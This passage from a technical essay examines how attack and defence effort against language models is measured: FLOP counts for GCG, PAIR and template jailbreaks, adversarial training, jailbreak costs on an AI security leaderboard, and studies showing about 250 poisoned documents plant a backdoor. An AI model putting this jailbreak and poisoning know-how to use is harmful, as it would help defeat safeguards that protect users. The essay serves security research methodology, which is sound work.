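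A shorter judge call would resolve the conflict. According to the appendix, the judge's input contains at most 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the reply, plus a page of instructions, so calls are unlikely to average 2,000 tokens. A call of about 500 tokens would take 8 TFLOP. One template step against the smallest model would then take 8.25 TFLOP and one GCG step 20.0, almost exactly the figures reported. The shorter call length is inferred from the arithmetic, but it allows an estimate of the average number of steps each attack had used per request by the time it reached 50%.

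| Target | Cost of a GCG step | GCG steps | Cost of a template step | Template steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 TFLOP | 1.0 | 8.25 TFLOP | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | 80 TFLOP | 2.2 | 9.5 TFLOP | 1.4 |
| 7 billion | 177 TFLOP | 2.3 | 11.5 TFLOP | 2.0 |

On this estimate, the twentyfold rise for GCG still comes mostly from compute per step, which rose ninefold, while the number of steps rose 2.3-fold. For templates, compute per step rose 1.4-fold and the number of steps doubled. Both attacks therefore took about twice as many steps against the larger model, and they differ mainly in how much the compute per step rose.

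The computation per template step barely rises with target size because most of it goes to the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target. If only the target's computation is counted, the total rises about 28-fold for templates from the smallest model to the largest, and about 32-fold for GCG. The difference in how well model size protects against the two attacks would then largely disappear at the 50% mark. Some of it remains at ten queries, a comparison that doesn't depend on computation. GCG's success rate there fell from 99% to 73% between the smallest and largest models, while that of templates fell only from 99% to 94%.

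It is debatable whether the attacker's total should include the operations used by a judge. Someone who wants a particular piece of harmful text can read the reply and decide whether it is good enough, but an automated attack on hundreds of requests needs a test for when to stop. Boreiko and colleagues count a judge only when it is part of the attack, which seems the better rule, though it makes the total depend on the attacker's method.

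In the study, GCG reached 50% against the base version of Tulu 3 with 59.3 TFLOP. This figure is puzzling because, by the formula, the search in a single step takes at least 168 TFLOP for a model of that size, even at the shortest length given. Comparisons of GCG's compute within the Qwen2.5 family therefore look safer than comparisons between that family and Tulu 3.

### The defender's bill

The same estimates give the compute needed for each part of adversarial training. A GCG iteration on an input of L tokens takes about 262NL floating-point operations: 128 forward passes at 2NL each, plus one forward and backward pass at 6NL. The table applies these estimates to one round of adversarial training in the classifier study, using the weakest and strongest attacks in its schedule.

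| Cost of one round | With 8 GCG iterations per example | With 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 1,000 examples | 6,000NL | 6,000NL |
| Searching for 200 adversarial examples | 419,200NL | 3,353,600NL |
| Search as a share of the total | 98.6% | 99.8% |

The search uses nearly all of the compute. These calculations somewhat overstate its share, because a computer can store its results for the text before the added string and reuse them for every trial. Howe and colleagues found that attacks at the start of the prompt take much more compute to run, since they prevent this reuse. But even if the text were 300 tokens long and each trial string needed fresh computation for only 15 of them, the search would use 5 times as much compute as the training at 8 iterations and 40 times as much at 64.

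A developer who does adversarial training with GCG therefore uses most of their compute to run GCG, as the attacker does, and a faster GCG would reduce compute similarly for both. A more efficient search that only the defender can use would reduce only the defender's compute. Howe and colleagues mention methods that perturb the model's internal activations instead of searching for actual text. A developer can train against these perturbations, but an attacker who can only type prompts can't use them. If such a method produced equally useful examples with a tenth of the compute, the defender's total compute would fall almost tenfold and the whole curve would shift left.

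The defence total leaves out testing. In Howe and colleagues' setup, testing one saved model on 500 examples, at 128 iterations each, can take 64,000 iterations, more than all the searches in a five-round training schedule. A developer who tested even one version this thoroughly could use more compute on testing than on the entire defence. An experimenter can reasonably treat the test as part of the measurement rather than the defence, but a company needs it to know whether its model is safe enough to release.

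Howe and colleagues had their software record the forward and backward passes, so their totals also depended on the software being correct. A bug sometimes made it record too few FLOP when an evaluation ran on several graphics processors, which affected the largest model, with 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers noticed the error because the same number of iterations should use the same share of pretraining compute for every Pythia model. For their figure of attack success on Spam, they rescaled the largest model's total by hand to match the others. The correction is sensible, but the largest model's compute in that figure now comes from the formula, so it can't be used to check the formula. A separate error moved the curves of the two smallest models too far to the right in a figure on accuracy during training against random tokens.

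Undercounting the operations used to attack the largest model makes it look easier to break than it is. This matters because the forecast that defence wins in the long run depends on how the required compute grows towards that end of the size range. Because the undercount happened only occasionally, it could have changed the shape of the model's curve as well as lowering it.

### What the count leaves out

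An attack that someone else has already worked out takes almost no FLOP to use. Boreiko and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack. They add that two of the attacks they compared start from prompts or strings that people prepared beforehand, so the FLOP counts leave out part of the effort. One of these, a random search that keeps any token change that helps, was the strongest attack they tested.

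They answer that ready-made material loses its value quickly because developers are likely to patch new models against it. The template results give reason to doubt this. Ehghaghi and colleagues used eight wrappers from a 2023 paper, including well-known role-play personas. Within ten queries, the wrappers succeeded on 94% of requests against the largest Qwen2.5 model, which came out in 2024. Developers also cannot patch a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The argument is stronger for closed models, whose developers can respond faster.

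The FLOP counts also leave out failed research. To test a defence that blocks unnatural text, Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack to get past it. They tried several variants of each attack and reported only the best, and they arrived at their version of the random search after some weaker attempts and a conversation with its inventors. The published FLOP cover only the runs of the final version. The defender's total similarly leaves out abandoned training runs and the work of choosing settings.

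PAIR uses an attacker model, and training that model also took compute. Howe and colleagues estimate that all but the smallest Qwen2.5 model were trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, so pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version took about 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10.5 × 10¹² = 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. PAIR needed 38.9 TFLOP per request to reach a 50% success rate against a target of the same size. An attacker would have to run it on about 11 billion requests to use as much compute as the pretraining did. Leaving out the training compute makes sense if the attacker downloads a free model, but not if they train one specifically to write jailbreaks.

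The method used by Ehghaghi and colleagues is hardest to apply to closed models, which are the systems most people use, because 2NL requires N and companies seldom publish it. Even if N were known, the total could be uncertain, because some models use only part of their parameters for each token or reason at length without showing the text. Ehghaghi and colleagues worked only with open models and used one with 8 billion parameters as a stand-in for a closed target.

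### Whether FLOP are the right unit

FLOP have two advantages. First, the count doesn't depend on the hardware. A faster chip or a better way of grouping requests can change the running time by a large factor without changing the arithmetic. Second, FLOP can be added across steps as different as a gradient step, a rewritten prompt and a judge's verdict, which have no other obvious common unit. A defender's training run can be measured on the same scale.

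FLOP counts don't depend on hardware, but Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out memory speed, delays and how much of the work can run in parallel. GCG can test its 128 strings in parallel, which suits graphics processors. A model writing a reply has to produce tokens one at a time, and the processor spends much of that time waiting for memory. Text generation may therefore take longer per FLOP than GCG search on the same machine, and ranking two attacks with similar FLOP totals by time instead could reverse their order.

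Sharing a unit doesn't make studies comparable either. Boreiko and colleagues ran GCG for up to 500 steps with 512 trial strings per step, while Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the same attack for up to 10 steps with 128 strings per step. For a target with 7 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, the first budget is about 360,000 TFLOP and the second is about 1,800 TFLOP, a 200-fold difference.

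Researchers also disagree about whether making an attack take more compute counts as security. Boreiko and colleagues compared two filters that reject high-perplexity text, which is text to which a language model assigns low probability. One filter looks up how often pairs of tokens occur in ordinary writing. The other rates the text with the target model itself, so the attacker must run that model on every candidate. Against a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the adapted random search succeeded on 62% of 50 requests with either filter, down from 90% with none.

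| Filter | Success rate | Median compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 34,200 TFLOP |
| Token pairs | 62% | 51,700 TFLOP |
| Target model's own rating | 62% | 234,000 TFLOP |

The second filter makes the attack take 4.5 times as much compute without lowering its success rate. Boreiko and colleagues think this creates a false sense of security, since a researcher with limited compute might run out before finding the jailbreak and conclude that the model is safe. Ehghaghi and colleagues hold that making an attack take more effort can be as good as lowering its success rate, because real attackers weigh the effort against the gain. Both can be right, since someone testing a model wants attacks to take little compute so that failures are found, while someone running it wants them to take a lot. But a factor of 4.5 deters only an attacker who was already close to giving up, and a determined one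 would care about the success rate of 62%.

The most serious objection to a single total is that attackers face limits other than compute. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that equal FLOP can mean very different exposure of the target model. Companies that run closed models limit requests per customer, look for signs of abuse and suspend accounts. By the estimates above, one GCG step against a 7-billion-parameter model, excluding the judge, uses as many FLOP as about 48 ordinary replies. An attacker can run that step in private on a downloaded copy, but using the same FLOP on templates against a hosted service means sending about 48 suspicious requests to a company that may be watching for them.

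For this reason, He and colleagues set the attack budget in target calls and record calls to the attacker's own model separately. Developers also face no real equivalent of the attacker's exposure, since they can attack their own models millions of times during training without risking suspension. A scale that counts an attacker's query and a developer's query equally therefore leaves out one of the defender's main advantages.

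## Dividing by pretraining compute

In many of their figures, Howe and colleagues divide the attacker's FLOP by the FLOP used to pretrain the target, which gives the attack's pretraining share. Each attack iteration takes more FLOP on a larger model, so they divide to make an attack with a given number of iterations count the same against every model.

For the Pythia models, the division removes this effect completely. They all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so pretraining a model with N parameters took

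6 × N × 300 × 10⁹ = 1.8 × 10¹² × N FLOP.

At 262 operations per parameter per token, one GCG iteration on a text of 200 tokens takes 52,400N FLOP, and its pretraining share is

52,400N / (1.8 × 10¹² × N) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁸.

The parameter count, N, cancels when attack compute is divided by pretraining compute, so the ratio is the same for the classifier with 7.6 million parameters as for the one with 11.6 billion. For a full attack of 128 iterations, the ratio is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶.

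So for Pythia models on a single task, attack compute as a share of pretraining compute is the number of iterations times a constant. Howe and colleagues report that an attack using a millionth of pretraining compute succeeded on half of the Spam examples before adversarial training, and on fewer than 10% after a small amount of it. If the emails average 200 tokens, a millionth of pretraining compute is about 34 iterations. The finding that attacking larger Pythia classifiers usually takes a larger share of pretraining compute therefore means that it usually takes more iterations.

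The constant depends on the length of the text and halves for a prompt of 100 tokens, so equal shares of pretraining compute on two tasks can mean different numbers of iterations. But shares can be used to compare different kinds of attack, and iteration counts can't. A RandomToken iteration is a single forward pass, or 400N. In their tests of classifiers without adversarial training, Howe and colleagues ran RandomToken for 1,280 iterations. On Spam and IMDB, they ran GCG for 10. By these estimates, RandomToken took 512,000N of compute and GCG took 524,000N, which is almost the same.

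### When the parameter count does not cancel

Developers rarely train all sizes of model on the same amount of text. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Pretraining then takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, and one GCG iteration uses 52,400N / 120N², or about 437/N, as much compute as pretraining.

| Parameters | Share of one iteration, 300 billion tokens at every size | Share of one iteration, 20 tokens per parameter |
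|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 billion | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 11.6 billion | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 billion | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Under the 20-token rule, an iteration against the smallest classifier would count for about 1,500 times as much as one against the largest. The strongest attacks in the study ran for only 128 iterations, so the largest model would have looked easier to attack even if it had needed all 128 and the smallest had needed only one. This calculation changes only the denominator and doesn't account for how training on a different amount of text might also change a model's robustness.

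For Qwen2.5, Howe and colleagues had to estimate the denominator because the developer has not published the number of training tokens for each model size. The full Qwen2.5 dataset has 18 trillion tokens. In the previous generation, Qwen2, the model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 7 trillion. Howe and colleagues assigned the full 18 trillion to the smallest Qwen2.5 model and, keeping the Qwen2 ratio, 10.5 trillion to the rest.

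This assumption shifts the smallest model's curve left by a factor of 1.7 relative to the others. Attacks on Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes need similar numbers of iterations, so this shift could by itself make the smallest model look easier to attack. Howe and colleagues observe that attacking larger Qwen2.5 models usually takes a larger share of their pretraining compute. In comparisons with the smallest model, at least part of that difference comes from the token estimate.

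Comparisons between families are even riskier. By these estimates, the Qwen2.5 models trained on 35 to 60 times as many tokens as the Pythia models, so the same attack uses a 35 to 60 times smaller share of pretraining compute on a Qwen2.5 model than on a Pythia model of the same size. Howe and colleagues show attacks on the two families in side-by-side plots, with each model adversarially trained using 0.001% of its pretraining compute. For models of the same size, that percentage means 35 to 60 times as much adversarial training in the Qwen2.5 plot. The plots therefore allow comparisons between sizes within a family, but not between families.

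The cancellation also fails when an attack uses much of its compute outside the target. The table divides Ehghaghi and colleagues' compute totals for a 50% success rate against Qwen2.5 chat models by pretraining compute, using the token estimates above. It gives the ratio for the 7-billion-parameter model as a multiple of the ratio for the smallest model.

| Attack | In FLOP | As a pretraining share | As a share, if every size trained on 10.5 trillion tokens |
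|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Templates | 2.8 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| PAIR | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Measured in FLOP, the larger model is harder to attack with all three methods. Measured as a share of pretraining compute, it is harder to attack only with GCG, and the other two methods need about a third of the share they need against the smallest model. PAIR's rewriting model and the judge stay the same size while the target's pretraining compute grows, so their contribution to the share shrinks. The token estimate also accounts for much of the GCG result, which falls from 2.4 to 1.4 without it.

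### What the division does to two kinds of plot

A plot of ASR against attack compute has one curve per model. Dividing attack compute by each model's pretraining compute shifts the curves sideways by different distances, which can create or remove crossings between them.

In a hypothetical experiment, one attack iteration succeeds on 20% of inputs against a small model and 5% against a model with ten times as many parameters. Each tenfold increase in iterations raises the attack's success rate by 30 percentage points against the small model and 40 against the large one. The experiment stops at 100 iterations.

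| Horizontal axis | Large model's curve moves | What the plot shows |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations, or share with equal tokens | Not at all | The curves cross at about 32 iterations and 65% |
| FLOP | Right, by a factor of 10 | No crossing, and the small model is easier to attack |
| Share with 20 tokens per parameter | Left, by a factor of 10 | No crossing, and the large model is easier to attack |

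All three plots contain the same measurements, and each curve has the same slope in all three, because a sideways shift on a logarithmic axis doesn't tilt a curve. Howe and colleagues often find that success rises more slowly with attack compute against larger models, and this finding doesn't depend on the denominator.

Converting a plot of attack effort against defence effort to shares of pretraining compute divides both coordinates by the same number, the model's pretraining compute P. On logarithmic axes, this shifts the curve parallel to the parity lines without changing its slope. The ratio of attack to defence compute also stays the same. Howe and colleagues draw these curves both in FLOP and as shares, and any level crossover in one version must also appear in the other.

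The order of the curves for different models can still change. If A = k × Dˢ in FLOP, then in shares

A/P = k × P^−(1−s) × (D/P)ˢ,

so the division lowers the curves of models with more pretraining compute. With a slope of 0.5, the Spam data imply that k grows roughly as N^0.7. For a model ten times larger, the curve is then 5 times higher in FLOP but only 1.6 times higher in Pythia pretraining shares. If pretraining compute grew as N², it would be half as high.

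The upward shift on which the long-run forecast relies can therefore shrink or reverse when the axes change. Comparing two models at the same defence share means assuming that developers increase defence compute in proportion to pretraining compute. The forecast may hold under that assumption but fail if defence compute grows at a different rate.

### Canale's reanalysis

Canale preregistered the reanalysis of the classifier data, publishing the protocol, analysis code and decision rule before looking at any results. The reanalysis covers eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, a roughly 342-fold range.

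The measure for each run is the defence compute used until a 128-iteration GCG attack succeeds on at most 10% of examples. The success rate must also be at most 10% at the next tested checkpoint, and accuracy on clean examples must stay within two points of its starting value. Howe and colleagues tested checkpoints only every few rounds, so each amount is known only to lie between two values. Canale fitted a power law to these intervals.

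Spam, the main task, had two runs per model size with different random seeds, and all 16 runs reached the target. The earlier estimates took their N^0.60 growth in defence compute from these runs. The defence compute needed to reach the target, as a share of pretraining compute, falls as N^−0.40. Counted in training examples, the requirement falls as N^−0.42, with a 95% interval of −0.52 to −0.31 for the exponent.

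The last two results are nearly equivalent. Pythia's pretraining compute is proportional to N, so the exponent for the share is the exponent for compute minus one. The compute for each training example, including its part of the search, is also roughly proportional to N, so total compute divided by N is roughly proportional to the number of examples. The remaining difference of 0.02 between the exponents would mean about 12% more compute per example per parameter at the largest size than at the smallest, which is well within the uncertainty.

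This also explains why two papers draw opposite-sounding conclusions from one dataset. Howe and colleagues describe larger models as more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient, because these models need fewer rounds but more FLOP. Canale classifies the same trend as "scaling helps". Any exponent between 0 and 1 fits both descriptions, since the compute required grows with N, but more slowly than N does.

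Canale's label depends on the assumption that the safety budget grows with pretraining compute. The effort needed to reach the target rose about 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Whether the target became easier or harder for the developer to reach depends on how much its safety budget rose over the same range.

| Defence budget grows as | Growth of the budget | Cost relative to the budget |
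|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | Rises 33-fold |
| N^0.5 | 18-fold | Rises 1.8-fold |
| N, like Pythia's pretraining | 342-fold | Falls about 10-fold |
| N², like pretraining with 20 tokens per parameter | 117,000-fold | Falls about 3,500-fold |

The second row is inconclusive because the interval for the exponent includes 0.5. The last row assumes that models with much more pretraining would take the same effort to defend, which can't be tested with this dataset.

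Canale applied the same analysis to three other tasks. Running several analyses makes it more likely that one gives a misleading result by chance, so the decision rule uses wider intervals, adjusted for eight analyses. Under this rule, scaling counts as helping only if the whole adjusted interval lies below 0.9.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Adjusted interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
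| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 | Scaling helps |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 | Scaling helps |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 | Undetermined |

Spam passes by only 0.01 and WordLength fails by 0.03, so the difference between their verdicts means little. All four estimates are well below 1, which is better evidence than any one verdict. The other four analyses used models trained against the weaker RandomToken attack. GCG's success rate never fell to 10% on any of these models, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. The compute needed to reach 10% was therefore censored in every case, and Canale could not estimate an exponent.

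The Spam estimate is fairly stable. Leaving out one model size at a time gives exponents from 0.55 to 0.66, and the exponent also stays below 1 with other targets and attack budgets. Counting only the parameters outside the embedding layers, which convert tokens into numbers, lowers the exponent to 0.45. Each seed on its own gives a similar exponent, 0.65 or 0.55, but the interval is too wide to support a conclusion.

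The training schedule is a more serious problem. The attack strengthens from 8 to 64 iterations over 60 rounds for the smallest models, but over only 5 rounds for the largest in this analysis. If a model passes the test only after training against attacks of about 40 iterations, it needs about 34 rounds on the long schedule and 3 on the short one. The small model would then need about twelve times as many examples, even if both models learned equally well from each example. The measured number of examples also falls about twelvefold from the smallest model to the largest. The assumption is crude, but the schedule alone could produce a trend of this size.

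The four smallest models all had the 60-round schedule, so they allow a partial check. If only the schedule mattered, they would all need the same number of examples, and the exponent for compute would be 1. Canale's estimate for them is 0.25, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87. This suggests that size helps even when the schedule is the same, but with only four sizes, the estimate of how much is imprecise. Canale considers the subset too small to rule out a bias from the recipe.

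In a second preregistered study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to stop giving unwanted answers, using the same recipe at every size and no attacker. The compute needed grew as N^−0.05 for false answers and N^0.48 for answers that favour things like seeking power. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the exponent was 0.89, which is too close to 1 to draw a conclusion. The number of examples needed can therefore fall as models grow, even if the training schedule doesn't change. But larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with, and when Canale required each model only to halve its own starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose from about 0.1 to 0.57. The exponents for false answers and power-seeking answers were also higher among larger models, at about 0.6 from 7 billion parameters up.

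### Counting poisoned documents

The second study also included a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor at each of the five model sizes Canale tested. The number of examples needed did not grow with model size, but the compute needed grew as N^1.01, about as fast as a budget proportional to N. Researchers studying how attackers plant backdoors have also had to choose between measuring a count and measuring a share.

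In data poisoning, an attacker puts text into a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 of these documents. The attack was a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

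The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. To separate the effect of data from that of model size, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and got similar results.

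In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues directly varied the percentage of poisoned data, from 0.1% to 5%. They resumed the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. After the same number of poisoned samples, the attack succeeded at similar rates whatever the percentage.

In fine-tuning, the amount of clean data mattered slightly. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In this formula, the number of poisoned samples needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. An 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the share required falls from 3% to 0.034%. They warn that other formulas could fit the same range, so the finding that the number stays nearly constant is more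 reliable than the formula itself.

The choice of unit changes the apparent threat. In this study, the measured requirement was 250 documents for every model size. Someone who assumed that attacks require 0.1% of the training data would conclude that large models are out of reach for most attackers, because 0.1% of the largest model's data is about 155,000 documents at the study's average of 1,680 tokens each.

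Souly and colleagues go further and conclude that attacks become easier as models grow. A constant count alone doesn't establish this, since writing 250 documents takes the same work whatever the model's size. The conclusion also requires their stated premise that a larger dataset gives attackers more places to insert text. This is plausible for text from the public web but would fail if developers of larger models chose their sources more carefully. The count may also be higher for behaviours more complicated than writing gibberish, and the researchers did not test whether these backdoors survive realistic safety training.

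In some experiments, the effect of the amount of poison can't be separated from the effect of its percentage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, so a fixed percentage of poison was also a fixed amount. Their attack succeeded more often against the larger models, whichever way the poison is measured. Similarly, a fixed number of GCG iterations is a fixed share of pretraining compute for the Pythia models.

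A percentage is the better measure when the harm comes from the training mixture as a whole. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. The loss of quality followed a power law in the corrupted fraction, though the exponent and the constant changed with model size and training time. The fraction was the natural variable because the corrupted text had no trigger for the model to learn and did damage by making up part of the data.

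Attempts to shift a model's opinions may fall between these cases. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used planted public comments to make models prefer one named thing over another. When the poison was a fixed percentage of tokens, its effect on the pretrained models stayed roughly the same from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. The effect also grew with the percentage of poisoned tokens. For the smallest model before tuning, the shift rose from 3 percentage points at 0.001% of tokens to 19 at 0.1%.

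The percentage of poisoned documents matters to a defender even when the attack depends on their number. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents amounted to one per 48 million training tokens for the smallest model and one per billion for the largest. A reviewer reading random samples would have to read about 22 times as much text to find one in the larger dataset.

### When the share answers a question

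Expressing the compute spent on robustness as a share of pretraining compute helps a developer divide up a training budget. If reaching a robustness target takes 0.03% of pretraining compute, the developer can do it without making the model noticeably smaller. If it takes 30%, they have to choose between robustness and capability. Pretraining compute is a fair denominator as long as it makes up most of the budget. If fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take a large part, the developer should divide by total training compute instead.

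For an attacker, the share matters if they could train a model without safeguards instead of attacking one. A 128-iteration GCG attack on 200 tokens uses 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ of a Pythia model's pretraining compute, so about 270,000 attacks would use as much compute as pretraining a similar model. For the larger Qwen2.5 models, the figure is about 9 million. The difference comes entirely from the Qwen2.5 models' longer pretraining and doesn't measure how well they resist attack.

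Even for this attacker, the target's pretraining compute may be the wrong denominator. The relevant figure is the least compute needed to obtain a model that would serve the same purpose. Howe and colleagues estimate that the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters was trained on about 1,500 tokens per parameter, 75 times the usual recommendation. Developers train small models for this long partly because small models take less compute to run for many users. An attacker who wants only a few hundred answers could probably get similar ability with less compute by training a larger model on less text. An attacker who can download a suitable open model needs no pretraining compute.

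Most attackers would never consider training a model, and someone else has already pretrained their target. Reaching a 50% success rate with GCG against that Qwen2.5 model takes about 400 TFLOP per request, whether the developer trained it on 7 trillion tokens or 18 trillion.

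## Dollar costs, and how often each side pays

Suppose a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, both round figures for illustration. Then 400 TFLOP would cost about a twentieth of a cent, and a million TFLOP about $1.40. Adversarially training the spam classifier with 2.6 billion parameters, which took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, would cost about $2.

An engineer on $100 an hour earns $2 in just over a minute and $4,000 in a week. Labour therefore makes up almost all of the dollar cost of an experiment this size, but FLOP totals leave it out. Labour still matters at a much larger scale. If a developer spent $100 million on pretraining and 0.03% of that on compute for adversarial training, that compute would cost $30,000, as much as seven to eight weeks of the same engineer's time.

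### When prices change the answer

Converting to dollars moves a crossover only if the two sides pay different prices for a FLOP. With a slope of 0.5, the crossover moves by a factor equal to the square of the price ratio.

The most obvious difference is the retail margin. Someone attacking a closed model has to buy access through its API, while the developer can attack the same model during training for the cost of the computing. If the retail price is four times that cost and the slope is 0.5, charging each side what it actually pays moves the crossover 16-fold. Companies seldom publish their margins, so outsiders can't make this correction precisely. The margin disappears for open models, which both sides can run on rented hardware. An attacker with free access or a stolen account pays nothing.

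Retail prices also differ greatly between models. *The Trojan Example* (2025) uses these list prices to cost an attack:

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | 1,000 tokens of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | 1.25 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | 0.28 cents |

The attack costs less than 2 cents per attempt against GPT-4o, and about 97% of each round's cost is the price of using the target's API. Doubling that price would almost double the cost of the attack without making the model any harder to fool.

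The same caution applies to the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the test requests in a domain. It tested 1,000 randomly assembled candidates on each model and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. That is one success per 16 candidates for Grok and one per 56 for Gemini, so testing a candidate cost roughly $3.70 for Grok and $5.00 for Gemini. Finding a jailbreak for Gemini therefore cost 4.8 times as much. Gemini's greater resistance accounts for a factor of 3.5, and the higher price of each test accounts for the rest. This split is approximate because the published costs include a correction for redundant candidates.

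These figures leave out most of the labour. They assume the attacker already has the researchers' software, and the researchers offer them as a relative comparison for anyone who doesn't. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, also put together 500 candidates by hand. Of these, 385 worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok and 231 on Gemini. At the same price per test, the API charges per jailbreak would fall to about $5 for Grok and $11 for Gemini. Hiring the red-teamer would save money if their work added less than about $53 per jailbreak for Grok, or $267 for Gemini.

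Relative prices can also change over time. Suppose the attacker pays only for API calls, while the defender's bill is half compute and half wages, both of which grow in proportion to the amount of defence. If API and compute prices halve and wages stay the same, the attacker's bill falls by 50% and the defender's by 25%. The ratio of the attacker's price to the defender's then falls by a third. With a slope of 0.5, this moves the crossover to 44% of its former position, whereas it would not have moved if wages had halved too.

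### What a defence costs the people who use it

A defender also loses money when a defence slows the service down, makes answers worse or refuses harmless requests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured some of these losses for 11 defences on six open models. Each defence is added around an existing model and, for example, checks the request, rewrites it or inspects the reply.

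The most protective defence was Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering. It reduced the share of unsafe requests that the Gemma model answered from 11% to zero. It also led the model to refuse more than half of a set of harmless requests that contain sensitive words. Those requests were written to be easily mistaken for harmful ones, so the set exaggerates the loss in ordinary use. The defences wrongly refused fewer requests when tested on 1,000 real user queries.

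A defence that takes little computing can still make a model less useful. A filter that rejects improbable text added almost no tokens but refused many ordinary queries. SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each request, used the most tokens, yet on the Mistral model it reduced the share of unsafe requests answered only from 28% to 27.5%. SmoothLLM was designed to disrupt strings like GCG's, and the unsafe requests contained none, so this test is somewhat unfair to it.

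Pricing these losses requires an estimate of what an answer is worth. Suppose each answer is worth 5 cents to the company and the defence wrongly refuses 2% of requests. The loss averages 0.1 cents per request, the same as adding 100 output tokens to every request at GPT-4o's price. Delay is harder to price. At 50 tokens a second, 1,000 extra tokens add 20 seconds, which would annoy someone chatting but hardly matter for a job that runs overnight.

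### One-off and recurring costs

Each side has some costs that it pays once and others that it pays repeatedly:

- T is what the defender pays once, for example for adversarial training.
- h is what the defence adds to the cost of each query, including the average loss from delays and wrong refusals. The defender pays it on all Q queries, most of which are harmless.
- S is what it costs to find an attack that works.
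- r is what it costs to use that attack once. Attackers pay it on each of M uses.

The defender's total cost is T + hQ and the attackers' is S + rM. In this invented example, T is $50,000, h is 0.02 cents, S is $500 and r is 5 cents.

| Queries Q | Attack uses M | Defender's total | Attackers' total | Who pays less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | $50,200 | $550 | Attackers |
| 100 million | 2 million | $70,000 | $100,500 | Defender |
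| 1 billion | 3 million | $250,000 | $150,500 | Attackers |

The side that pays less changes twice across the rows, although the model and the attack stay the same. At low volume, the attackers pay less because finding the attack costs far less than training the defence. At high volume, these one-off costs hardly matter, and the totals depend on the share of queries that are attacks. The defender pays less if that share is above h/r, which is 0.4% here. The share is 2% in the middle row, so the defender pays less there, and 0.3% in the last row, where the attackers pay less. The answer to Jervis's question of how many dollars of defence offset a dollar of attack therefore depends on M and Q.

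The number of uses also affects which kind of defence is worth buying. Raising S from $500 to $5,000 costs attackers an extra $4,500 however often they use the attack. Raising r by 1 cent costs them an extra $10 over 1,000 uses but $20,000 over 2 million. Making an attack harder to find is therefore a better deterrent than making each use more expensive when the attacker needs it only a few times, and the reverse is true when they need it constantly.

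Adding up all attackers' costs makes sense when the question is how much the two sides spend in total. A person deciding whether to attack will consider only their own costs, and that person's share of S is zero if someone else has already published a working jailbreak. Patches raise attackers' costs, because attackers have to pay S again each time the developer blocks the current method. The developer may likewise have to pay T again for each new model.

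### Charging the attacker for more than one input

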